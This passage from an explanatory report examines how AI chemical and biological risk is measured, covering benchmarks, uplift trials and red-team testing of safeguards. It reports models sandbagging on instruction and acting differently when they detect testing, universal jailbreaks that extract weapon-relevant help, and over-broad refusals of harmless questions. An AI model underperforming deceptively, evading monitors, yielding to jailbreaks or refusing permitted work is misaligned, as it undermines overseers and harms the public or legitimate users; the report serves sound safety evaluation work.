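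AISI acknowledges it may be underestimating what models can do. It often cannot train a model further on the kind of task it is testing, it doesn't give models as much computing power as they could use, and it doesn't always build a scaffold for the specific test. Other tests have similar limits. MedChemBench gave models a single attempt with no tools, as IT之家 notes, whereas a working chemist can search the literature and run software.

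Expert prompting may overstate what a beginner would obtain from a model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that in the biology trial of novices that Zhang described, models working alone often did better than novices working with models, so the novices were not getting the best from them. A skilled team, however, may obtain more than simple questions would show. Testers need results from both kinds of prompting if their threat models include both kinds of attacker.

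Safeguards can also lower a model's score if the grading software counts refusals as wrong answers. If a developer publishes only the scores of the model with its safeguards on, the model looks less dangerous than it would be after a successful jailbreak.

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI has confirmed that models can do this when told to. They can even fail dangerous tasks while performing normally on harmless ones. A set of chemistry questions is easy to recognise as a test, so a model trying to appear harmless could tell when to fail.

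AISI searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs that a model had underperformed without being told to. An automated monitor checked the models' answers and written reasoning and found no stated intention to underperform, though in a few cases a model detected that it was being tested and behaved differently. This is only moderately reassuring about the models of 2025, because a model could underperform without writing that it intended to.

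AISI has also tried deception probes, which look for signs of sandbagging in a model's internal activity. On small models, the probes worked well at every level of difficulty, while monitors that read only the text got worse as the tasks got harder. On a larger model with a more complex task, both became less accurate, probably because hard tasks produce more genuine mistakes, which are hard to distinguish from deliberate ones. Further training on similar tasks is another possible check because it can bring out an ability the model has been withholding, but it requires the access that AISI often lacks.

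### What makes a score too high

The usual worry is that the questions, or papers containing the answers, were in the model's training data. Fenkell told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they learn the particular questions better than the subject. He gave this as the reason for keeping DualChem's questions away from models. AISI's question sets are also private.

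A model that has memorised a correct and dangerous answer can still repeat it to an attacker. But if the test questions have leaked, testers can't reliably infer from the model's score how well it would answer the thousands of questions that are not in the test. They can check for memorisation with unpublished questions, like those in AgentHarm.

Testers can also use only new material. Scale AI's *SciPredict*, which tests whether models can predict the results of experiments, uses papers that first appeared online after 31 March 2025. This works only for models whose training data ends earlier, because newer models may have been trained on those papers. *onepot-Bench 0* argues for unpublished experimental results, which stay out of training data for longer but are expensive and available to few testers. OpenAI built MedChemBench from published papers and patents, and says it cannot rule out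 that models had already seen some of them.

Marking can also introduce errors. A language model that marks open-ended answers may reward a confident answer that is wrong, or penalise a correct one that is worded unusually. AISI says that validating its automatic markers remains a significant focus. Specialists can check the software by marking a sample of the same answers and measuring how often the marks agree.

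The answer key can also be wrong. *ChemExplain* examined 414 questions that two or three of its eight experts had missed. If the key had been wrong, those experts should mostly have agreed on another answer. In 77.5% of cases they chose different wrong answers, which suggests that the experts were mistaken rather than the key.

### What testers should publish

Readers can judge these problems only if testers explain what they did. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting the results of chemical and biological benchmarks. It has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test. They cover the threat model, the number and type of questions, marking, the safeguards active during the test, elicitation, uncertainty and the human baseline. Under the standard, testers should also state in advance which result would show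 that a capability is present or absent. The standard covers only the quality of the reporting, so a poor test can meet it.

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the reports that accompanied OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released in spring 2025. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report did some of what the standard requires. No report did so for the other seven. None of the reports included an example question, fully described the elicitation, or specified what evidence would overturn its conclusions. All three assessors had helped to write the standard, and the companies had published their reports before it existed, so the marks are more useful for identifying what the reports left out than for assigning blame.

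Adding a missing baseline can change how a result is interpreted. Google had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not how it compared with human experts. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications to Google's chart. Gemini outscored the experts on three of the tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One of the human scores came from a harder version of the test, so the comparison on that test favors Gemini.

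Government testers face the same questions. AISI's report states the size of its question sets, the expert baselines, the number of attempts and its own limitations. It does not name the models or give an example of a chemistry question, and it withholds its methods for high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. When details are too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer show them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety or security institute, which then publicly confirms them. AISI could do this for a company's tests, but another body would need to check AISI's own.

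## Does a high chemistry score mean a novice could make a weapon?

A high chemistry score is evidence that a model can give correct advice. It does not on its own mean that a novice could follow that advice and overcome every other obstacle to making a weapon. Researchers have only begun to test whether novices could, and mostly in biology.

### What a score leaves out

A high chemistry score does not by itself show that a novice could make a weapon. A model that answers hard questions as well as a specialist gives a beginner a specialist's advice only if the beginner knows what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. Even with that advice, the beginner may not be able to do what a specialist can, because a specialist's ability doesn't depend on knowledge alone.

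Someone who wanted to make a chemical weapon would need materials that governments and suppliers watch, and hands-on skill that people mostly learn through practice and struggle to put into words. Making enough of a substance to harm many people is a different problem from making a small amount. The maker would also have to survive the work, deliver the weapon to its victims and keep the project secret. A model might offer advice on any of this, but a chemistry quiz tests almost none of it.

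Even people who already have the knowledge can fail to overcome these obstacles. In the early 1990s, the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo had university-trained chemists and, by many estimates, hundreds of millions of dollars. Its weapons plant never worked as planned, accidents hurt its own members, and its attacks fell far short of what it intended. Even so, its attacks in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo underground in 1995 killed more than 20 people and injured thousands.

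Each additional stage that must go right also lowers the chance of completing a task. Suppose an amateur baker must get six stages of a wedding cake right and has a 50% chance at each. If the stages are independent, these chances multiply, so the chance of a finished cake is one in 64, or about 1.6%. A recipe that removes all the risk from one stage only doubles this, to about 3.1%. Advice that raises the chance at every stage to 70% would lift the total to nearly 12%. Moderate help throughout a task can therefore matter more than excellent help with one part, and a test of one part will not show which kind of help a model gives.

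### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial tests the person and the model together. Researchers recruit people who resemble the attacker in the threat model and randomly assign them to two groups. One group may use the internet and a model, and the other may use only the internet. Both groups attempt the same harmless task, and assessors judge the results without knowing who had the model.

Each part of the design prevents a different mistake. If participants chose their own group, the most motivated might all choose the model and succeed because of their motivation. With random assignment, any such difference between the groups is due to chance. The control group shows what people could have done without the model, and the lack of one is a point of dispute over the GAO's chatbot tests. Researchers should also name the main outcome in advance, so that they can't pick the most striking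 of many results afterwards.

The result should come with a confidence interval, a range of effects that are reasonably compatible with the data. When the result is a ratio between the groups, 1 means no difference. An interval from 2 to 5 is good evidence that the model helped. With an interval from 0.5 to 4, the model could have halved people's success, quadrupled it, or made no difference.

Many trials report an odds ratio, which is easy to mistake for a ratio of probabilities. Suppose 20 out of 100 beginners manage to assemble a wardrobe from printed instructions, and 50 out of another 100 manage it with a video. The probability of success is 2.5 times as high with the video (50% against 20%). Odds are successes divided by failures, so they rise from 20/80, or 0.25, to 50/50, or 1, which gives an odds ratio of 4. The two ratios are close only when success is rare in both groups.

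### Results on paper and on screen

AISI asked people without a scientific background to write laboratory protocols for a virology procedure. AISI found that those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, compared with a group that had only the internet. The confidence interval ran from 2.8 to 7.9, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. But what an odds ratio of 4.7 means in practice depends on how many people succeed without a model:

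| Success with the internet only | Success at 4.7 times the odds | Ratio of the two probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9% | 4.4 |
| 5% | 20% | 4.0 |
| 20% | 54% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 |

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use In Silico Biology Tasks*, which reports a computer-based trial by Scale AI, SecureBio and university researchers, describes novices with models as "4.16× more accurate" than the control group. But 4.16 is an odds ratio, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, and not a ratio of accuracies. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. That is still a large gain. On three of the four tests with an expert baseline, novices with models beat experts who had worked without AI.

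The trial had 57 participants and was only partly randomized. Ten people without a science or engineering background alternated between working with and without models. The other 47, who could program, mostly did one long task each, with or without models. Some participants had experience testing language models, which a typical novice would not have.

### Results in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest test of practical work. Their organisation, Active Site, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Five tasks, including measuring liquids, growing cells and producing a harmless virus, represented the work of making a virus from a known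 genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Researchers randomly chose 77 participants to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The other 76 had only the internet. The main outcome, set in advance, was completing the three core tasks. Four people with models completed all three (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%).

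This result leaves open whether models help or hinder people in a laboratory. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a large reduction in success to more than a doubling. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds.

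The team then pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model to get a more sensitive estimate. Success on a typical task was an estimated 1.42 times as likely with a language model, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect was positive. The team chose this analysis after seeing that the main one was weak, so the result deserves less confidence than one from a method fixed in advance. The group with language models also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that made up the work. The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with language models and 55% without.

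### Why the results seem to disagree

The trials measured different kinds of success. A model can write most of a protocol or an exam answer, and the person only has to recognise that it is good and submit it. In the computer-based trial, participants' answers often seemed to contain text written by the model. But growing cells requires hands and eyes, which the model doesn't have. Scale AI itself points out that people would still have to put what they learned on screen into practice.

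In one of the computer-based tasks, the researchers gave every participant the scientific paper that described the method they needed, and the advantage of having a model disappeared. The group with models scored 53% and the control group 58%, a difference that could be due to chance. Models may have helped more in the other tasks because the main difficulty there was finding and piecing together information. The evidence from this task is weak, though, because the participants' version of the question accidentally left out a required section, some models refused to help, and the models had not received the paper.

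In the laboratory, the difficulty was often practical. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with employees of the US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory, started from the premise that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge for an untrained person. Participants in Hong's trial, even those who had AI models, named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold an instrument. Participants with models could have shown them photographs of their own work, but 40% never did.

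The models also made mistakes that beginners could not catch. In the DNA assembly task, they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. People with models asked for materials sooner than the control group but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Over the eight weeks, the people with models came to see them as less useful, while the control group became more convinced that a model would have helped.

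AISI reports that in its internal studies, novices with a model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link for growing cells. AISI's finding could mean that continued use helps, or that people whose experiments were going well had more reason to keep asking questions. AISI does not describe a control group for these studies in its report, so they are weaker evidence of uplift than its protocol trial.

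The small number of successes in Hong's trial does not fully explain the gap between the results on paper and in the laboratory. If models had given people 4.7 times the odds of completing the core tasks, the success rate would have risen nearly fourfold, from 6.6% to about 25%. The trial's interval for that increase stops at 2.62 times. An effect at the bottom of AISI's range, 2.8 times the odds, would fall just inside the interval because it would raise the success rate about 2.5 times. So an advantage as large as the one AISI found on paper probably did not carry over to the laboratory, at least with the models of mid-2025 and the time available, though a smaller one may have.

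### Can biology stand in for chemistry?

In the newsletter article *Mind the Chemical Gap*, osint4cbrne writes that OpenAI's safety policy treats biological and chemical capability as one category and uses biology tests to judge when it reaches the highest risk levels. Because the two kinds of weapon need different materials, osint4cbrne argues, those tests could miss a rise in chemical capability.

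*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) allows a direct comparison of the two fields. The researchers tested an unreleased model for Amazon with help from the consultancy Nemesys Insights. They asked 527 non-experts to write attack plans for invented scenarios. The groups for the chemical scenario had 137 people, each with some college chemistry but no chemistry degree. Some planned with the model from the start, some with only the internet, and some planned without the model and then revised their plans with it. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

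The specialists rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 69% of the chemical plans made with its help, but in only 19% of the biological ones. Yet the study found no material uplift in either field. In chemistry, the model did not measurably improve the scientific content of the plans. It helped more with the practical side when people revised existing plans, and this effect came close to the study's threshold. The study is probably the best public evidence on the question, and in it, expert-level chemistry advice did not make non-experts' plans materially better than the internet did.

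The study is limited because the developer tested its own model and nobody had to carry out a plan. The team says it balanced the groups by experience with language models but does not mention random assignment. The study counted a gain as material uplift only if it was statistically significant, reached 10% of the scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans, so a real but smaller effect would not have passed. The specialists also put the average chance that the model-assisted chemical plans would cause mass casualties at 11% or more, which was above the study's benchmark from past attempts. That figure is an opinion about written plans, and it does not separate what the model added from what people could have found online.

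No public trial appears to have compared novices working in a chemistry laboratory with and without a model. *We Need a Baseline for LLM-Aided Experiments*, a forum thread, points out that such a comparison lacks even a baseline, because nobody knows how much instruction an amateur needs to carry out an ordinary chemical synthesis. A commenter adds that Anthropic ran practical trials for biological risks and acknowledged that it had not done so for chemical ones. Guesses about the chemistry baseline are unlikely to be better than those of Hong's team, which consulted experts and ran a pilot but still overestimated how many novices would complete the core tasks and underestimated how many would manage to grow cells.

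### The OPCW and its advisers

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, has looked at AI both as a threat to the treaty and as a tool for enforcing it. In October 2024 it held a conference on the subject in Rabat with the Moroccan government (OPCW, 2025). Its Scientific Advisory Board set up a temporary working group in January 2025, which had 15 experts according to the AiXist Consortium (2025), a non-governmental organisation. The group's final report, *Artificial Intelligence* (OPCW, 2026), came out in March 2026.

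The group had to consider what AI newly makes possible, for good or ill. Its other questions, listed in an April 2026 presentation (OPCW, 2026), included AI's limitations, tools for the OPCW's own work, responsible use, and the risks and indicators of misuse. One of the group's four subgroups dealt with the prediction, synthesis and production of chemicals. The others covered data reliability and protection, combining data from different sources, and simulation and training.

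According to the newsletter osint4cbrne, the report is mainly optimistic about AI, which could help inspectors sift through countries' declarations and check reports of attacks. The newsletter also presents the report as the first acknowledgement at treaty level that biology tests are a poor guide to chemical risk. Its footnote does not support this, because the commentary it cites dates from November 2025, four months before the report appeared. The argument about biology tests may well be right, but it should not be attributed to the OPCW.

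Osint4cbrne points out that existing chemical tests measure whether a model knows dangerous chemistry or refuses to discuss it, but not whether it can help an analyst spot a secret weapons programme in trade records, satellite images and other public material. The OPCW would need to know how often such a tool misses a real programme and how often it raises a false alarm. These results would also help in estimating an attacker's chances, because better detection makes a secret project harder.

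### How worried should people be?

A sceptic can point out that Hong's trial made the work much easier than it would be for a real attacker. Participants had a working laboratory, a stock of materials, unfiltered models and no need for secrecy, and the trial simplified some of the work. Even so, about 95% of those with models did not complete the core tasks. The Amazon study also suggests that expert-level chemistry advice need not produce better written plans than the internet does. On this view, test scores have risen because models are good at tests, but the main barriers to making a chemical weapon are physical.

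One reason to worry is the age of the evidence. Hong's participants mostly used models from the first half of 2025. An earlier trial by the research organisation RAND, which Gupta and colleagues describe, found that models from summer 2023 gave no significant benefit to people writing biological attack plans. AISI later found a large benefit for written protocols. The tasks differed, so comparing the two results doesn't cleanly measure progress, but a null result in the laboratory could go out of date in the same way. People are also learning to use models better, and the novices in the computer-based trial did not use all the help available.

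Small gains can also matter when many people have access to the same model. If one would-be attacker in a thousand would succeed without AI, a 1.4-fold improvement would add 0.4 successes per thousand, and those extra successes could be catastrophic. In principle, a gain of that size at every stage would compound, as in the baker's example. Hong's data show little sign of this so far. The pooled estimate for the three core tasks together was 1.32, no larger than the estimate for a typical single task.

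Novices may also be the wrong people to test. Someone with partial training can ask better questions and spot bad answers, and so may gain more from a model than a beginner. One commenter on *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests recruiting PhD students or postdoctoral researchers. Real attackers can have trained people, as Aum Shinrikyo did.

The sceptic has the stronger case about complete beginners using the models of mid-2025. The evidence is consistent with those models helping beginners modestly, and makes a dramatic benefit unlikely. We can conclude much less from it about people with some training, and almost nothing about practical chemistry or the much stronger models of 2026. A high chemistry score today is therefore a good reason to run a trial, but on its own it is poor evidence that a novice could make a weapon.

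### What the UK's new lab could add

In October 2026 the UK government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* reprints the announcement, which says the lab will be an independent non-profit with £100 million of public money. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more, mostly as computing power and credits for using their models. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, sees the lab as part of a strategy of creating institutions outside existing departments to monitor and use AI.

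The lab will first work on detecting outbreaks earlier and speeding up vaccines and treatments. The announcement mentions neither uplift trials nor chemical weapons, and Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* noted that details of the lab's remit had yet to emerge. The lab could still fill part of the gap, because it will have access to leading models and its partners include the UK Health Security Agency and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which has long worked on chemical as well as biological defence.

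Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* argues for repeating laboratory trials regularly as models and users improve. The lab could do that on a larger scale. A trial would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as Hong's had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% success rate in Hong's control group. It would need fewer people if it tracked progress step by step or used tasks that more beginners can finish. A parallel trial with an ordinary, harmless chemical procedure would supply the baseline that chemistry lacks.

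The lab would need to protect such trials from its backers' influence. OpenAI and Anthropic would provide the models under test and much of the lab's resources, and an alarming result could hurt them. It would help to register the design in advance, publish the outcome whatever it was, and have AISI or another outside body mark the results.

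## How do official red teams test whether safeguards hold?

Laboratory trials take months, and developers release new models faster than that, so a developer must often decide whether to release a model without knowing how much it could help someone make a weapon. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in its assessment of chemical and biological risks that its Mythos 5 model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A developer that cannot rule out serious help has to show that its safeguards would keep an attacker from getting it. Red teams test the safeguards by trying to get past them.

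### The layers around a model

The first layer is the model itself, which the developer trains to refuse harmful requests. The second consists of filters, usually smaller AI models called classifiers, which read the request and the answer and can block either. The third is account monitoring, in which the developer looks for suspicious patterns in a person's use and can restrict or ban the account.

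AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) groups protections by purpose. System safeguards, such as refusals and filters, work against someone who already has access to the model. Access safeguards, such as identity checks, keep attackers out. Maintenance safeguards keep the others effective as new attacks appear, for example by paying people who report jailbreaks.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has several protections against cyber misuse. According to OpenAI's April 2026 system card, the safety document that accompanies a model, a fast classifier picks out material about computer security. A second model then judges how dangerous each answer is and blocks the riskiest ones. Accounts that trigger enough warnings go to automated review and sometimes to a person. Verified security professionals can get help that other users cannot. When the classifiers in Anthropic's Fable 5 detect a cyber request,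 an older and weaker model answers instead.

Several layers of safeguards protect better than one. If each of three layers missed one harmful request in ten, and the misses were unrelated, only one request in a thousand would get through. In practice more would get through, because attackers look for requests that all three layers miss. Red teams therefore need to test the complete system as well as its parts.

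### What the testers record

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), written by a team that included researchers from AISI and the non-profit Redwood Research, describes a full procedure for a hypothetical developer. Specialists first write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need. Red-team members then try to get the protected model to answer them. Graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model gives without safeguards. This produces a curve for each tester that relates hours of work to the number of requests answered.

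Testers look above all for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many different requests. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk for the research non-profit FAR.AI, AISI's red-team leader Xander Davies says that a harmful project takes many exchanges with a model, so an attacker needs a method that works consistently. A universal jailbreak is therefore a much more serious failure than a single toxic remark from a chatbot.

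The invented results below are for two chatbots that discuss detective novels and should not reveal the endings. The red team tried to get the endings of 50 novels from each.

| Measure | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Expert time to the first success | 10 minutes | 40 hours |
| Endings the same method obtained, out of 50 | 46 | 4 |
| Average quality of those answers, from 0 to 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
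| Warnings the monitoring system raised | 0 | 70 |
| Harmless questions wrongly refused, out of 1,000 | 5 | 60 |

Chatbot A gave away the equivalent of about 41 complete endings (46 × 0.9) after ten minutes of work, while Chatbot B gave away two after a week. A test that recorded only whether each chatbot's safeguards were broken would score them the same.

Bans add to the attacker's effort, but they also leave testers less time to look for weaknesses. Clymer and colleagues suggest leaving bans off in the main test, telling testers when they would have lost an account, and adding time to their score for each ban. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account. If Chatbot B's owner banned an account after every 20 warnings, 70 warnings would mean three bans. At five hours per new account, the total effort would rise from 40 hours to 55.

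To estimate risk from the hours an attack takes, the developer also needs to know how long attackers would persist. If 1,000 people want the endings, 600 of them would spend ten minutes trying, and three would spend 55 hours, Chatbot A would fail against 600 people and Chatbot B against three. Clymer and colleagues do a similar calculation for serious harm, and subtract the risk that would exist if the developer had never released the model. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* argues that developers could set thresholds on such measurements and base release and access decisions on them.

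The model's weak point is its figure for how long would-be poisoners keep trying. A red team can measure its own hours, but nobody has good data on poisoners' persistence, so the figure is based on experts' judgement. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that researchers can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability but need to do more work to relate that difficulty to overall risk.

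Test results should also include how often a chatbot wrongly refuses harmless requests, because otherwise it could score well by refusing everything. Anthropic said at Fable 5's launch that it had deliberately made the safeguards cautious and that harmless requests would sometimes trigger them. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of biology questions affected "sometimes comically" broad. The advisers OpenAI consulted on GPT-5.5 warned that blocking too much would hinder people who defend computer systems. AISI's published findings on safeguards include no rate of wrong refusals, so they do not show how much the improvement affected legitimate users.

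### What AISI's red team found

AISI's best-known result compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed ten minutes to find and use a publicly known weakness in the first system, while the second took an expert more than seven hours and required a new attack. Both attacks were universal jailbreaks for biological misuse, and they worked about equally well. AISI puts the difference in effort at 40-fold and expects that a novice would need far longer.

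The comparison shows that determined developers can make a model much harder to misuse. It is weaker evidence of a general trend, because it covers only two systems and one of the best-defended subjects. AISI does not name the systems, and it tested only whether they complied with requests.

By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. Answers obtained with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those from a similar model without safeguards. AISI also told The New York Times that it got AI systems to share instructions for making chemical and biological weapons, though the newspaper does not report whether anyone checked that the chemical instructions would work.

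Protection varied widely between developers. Some recent systems failed against basic jailbreaks that anyone could find, while others took specialists many hours to break. AISI attributes the difference mainly to how much effort and money each company put into its defences. More capable models were not reliably safer. In data from a public competition, models' scores on a hard science test explained less than 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attack (R² = 0.097).

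AISI also often found it much easier to get harmful help outside biology, partly because some filters cover only one subject. Models answered some harmful requests without any jailbreak. AISI has not published a separate figure for chemistry. A developer's strong result in biology is therefore weak evidence that its chemistry safeguards are equally good, especially since so many chemistry questions have legitimate uses.

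In Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, called the improvement in safeguards "a really positive story" but added that much was still worth watching.

### Results from 2026

In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Attackers can now pay for computing to do some of the searching, so expert hours are a less complete measure of effort, and testers may need to count money as well as time.

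The six-hour attack that The New York Times described was apparently on GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI's system card, it was a universal jailbreak that succeeded on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. The 2025 biology test took a similar time, but the two tests covered different subjects and models, so the similarity does not show that progress has stopped.

For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI measured how much it cost to find jailbreaks for four leading models with the same automated tools. The test requests covered subjects including chemical, biological and cyber attacks. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. Finding one that worked across every subject cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak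 for Anthropic's Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

These prices are for an attacker with FAR.AI's tools and little skill. For some models, expertise increased the number of working jailbreaks about tenfold. Even $14,000 may be within reach, since Clymer and colleagues define their novice attacker as someone with up to $30,000. FAR.AI's results are compatible with AISI's record of breaking every system it had tested, because AISI used specialists, often with inside information, and FAR.AI deliberately held back some attacks.

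OpenAI reports that its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but attackers can try again. If ten attempts were independent, at least one would get past Astra's refusals 59% of the time. Retries of the same method are probably not independent, however, and attackers would still face filters and account monitoring. Those additional safeguards may explain why GPT-5.6 Sol did so well in FAR.AI's test despite its lower refusal rate.

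### Models with public weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine its answers. Some developers publish them, which lets anyone run the model on their own computers. This removes most of the layers of safeguards, because users can switch off the filters, the developer cannot see or ban an account, and nobody can repair copies already downloaded. AISI says basic methods can also remove the trained refusals cheaply. In its tests, AISI broke the safeguards of models with public weights about as quickly as those of the worst-defended private models.

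One alternative is to remove dangerous knowledge from the model's training data. AISI tested this on specialised biology models that work with proteins and reported in October 2026 that it was effective and left other abilities largely intact. But anyone with the weights can train the model further, which might undo the protection. The result also may not hold for a chatbot that learned chemistry from thousands of ordinary textbooks and papers.

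Public models also limit what safeguards on private ones can achieve. In July 2026 AISI found that two leading public models matched the cyber abilities of private models released four to seven months earlier. If the gap in chemistry is similar, good safeguards on the best private model would delay an attacker by only months. AISI calls such a delay an "adaptation buffer", when governments and others can prepare. For chemical weapons, they could tighten checks on purchases of materials, which would work against an attacker whatever model they used.

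### Find, report, fix and retest

AISI works with developers to inform governments about risks and to help companies strengthen their systems. Counting failures alone does not strengthen a system, so the second purpose depends on a repeated process in which the red team finds and reports a weakness, the developer changes the safeguards, and the team attacks again.

In May 2025, UK AISI began testing the protections against biological misuse in GPT-5 and in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). OpenAI gave the testers unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with some protections removed, and its internal rules on biological misuse. The testers could also read the reasoning of the AI models that monitored conversations. OpenAI switched off account bans and, when useful, other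 protections, so that AISI could examine one part at a time.

The two teams met about once a week until GPT-5's release in August. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded by changing the product, correcting how it enforced its rules, and training its classifiers on the jailbreaks AISI had found. Some of the weaknesses were in how OpenAI had configured the product, which had let harmful material pass without any check, and testing the model alone would not have revealed them.

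According to OpenAI, AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end of testing. Universal jailbreaks still existed, but finding one took sophisticated methods and set off many warnings, so a real attacker would probably have been banned first. These results are encouraging, but they were reported by the company under test, without before-and-after figures. Account bans were also switched off during testing, so the claim that an attacker would have been banned first is a prediction that the tests did not check.

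Red teams cannot always confirm that a developer's fixes work. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after AISI's six-hour attack, but a configuration problem in the version OpenAI supplied kept AISI from verifying the final protections. OpenAI says other outside testers found that the launch version blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks they had verified. For Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check that old weaknesses had not returned.

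CAISSI, then called CAISI, also worked with both companies. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave both institutes early versions of its classifiers, details of how they worked, and the classifiers' live scores during an attack. One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, because blocking only that attack would have left similar attacks possible.

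In July 2025 CAISI also found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an intruder take over the computer session the agent was using and impersonate its user. Its demonstration attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Because the attack targeted the product's users, the case is evidence of how quickly a developer can fix a flaw, not of how well the model refuses to help a user who wants a weapon.

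Companies give all this access voluntarily. AISI signed a further agreement with Microsoft in May 2026 that includes safeguard testing, but a company can also decline, as Anthropic did with its latest model that September. AISI's reliance on goodwill may be one reason its trend figures leave out company names. Without the names, customers cannot use the figures to choose a better-protected model, as they can with FAR.AI's leaderboard.

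### Does inside access make the tests unfair?

OpenAI points out that some of the failures would be much harder to find without AISI's inside information and exemption from bans, which real attackers would not have. AISI's testers are also unusually skilled. A critic could fairly say that a jailbreak found under these conditions is weak evidence of what a lone beginner could do. GAO's auditors avoided this problem by testing publicly available chatbots.

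Google DeepMind gives red teams extra advantages because a real attacker might put in much more effort. A red team has days or weeks, while attackers have as long as the model is available, and there are more of them. Clymer and colleagues want testers to be more competent than the average novice attacker for a similar reason, so that if the test is wrong, it underestimates the safeguards.

Attackers can also share what they find. If one of the three persistent readers posted a working method for Chatbot B, the 600 who would spend only ten minutes could use it too, without spending 55 hours. Some of FAR.AI's successful jailbreaks used components from public forums and code repositories.

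The critic is right that seven expert hours is almost certainly too low an estimate for a beginner who starts from nothing, but it could be too high for someone who copies a published method. AISI's times are much more useful for comparing systems tested under the same conditions than for predicting how long a real attacker would need.

If attackers share methods, how quickly a developer fixes its safeguards matters as much as how hard they are to break the first time. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that updates its safeguards every 24 hours. After release, its red team keeps watching social media and black markets, and buys jailbreaks there if the price falls to what a novice might pay. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI have backed public programmes through which outsiders can report ways around safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK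 NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they warned that sorting the reports could take a lot of work and that a developer needs sound basic security before it invites them.

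## What did US auditors show with covert tests of four chatbots?

In spring 2026, auditors from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and asked for help with planning attacks. All four chatbots refused at first, but within 12 hours of testing each had given the auditors information they could use in a plan. The developers did not know about the tests. GAO dated its report, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, 16 October 2026 and released it on 18 November.

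One scenario was a bombing meant to cause mass casualties, and the other was an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic damage. The study is therefore only indirect evidence about chemical weapons and elections. It is still relevant to both as a rare public case of a government acting out misuse from the first request to a finished plan, with products anyone could use.

### How GAO ran the tests

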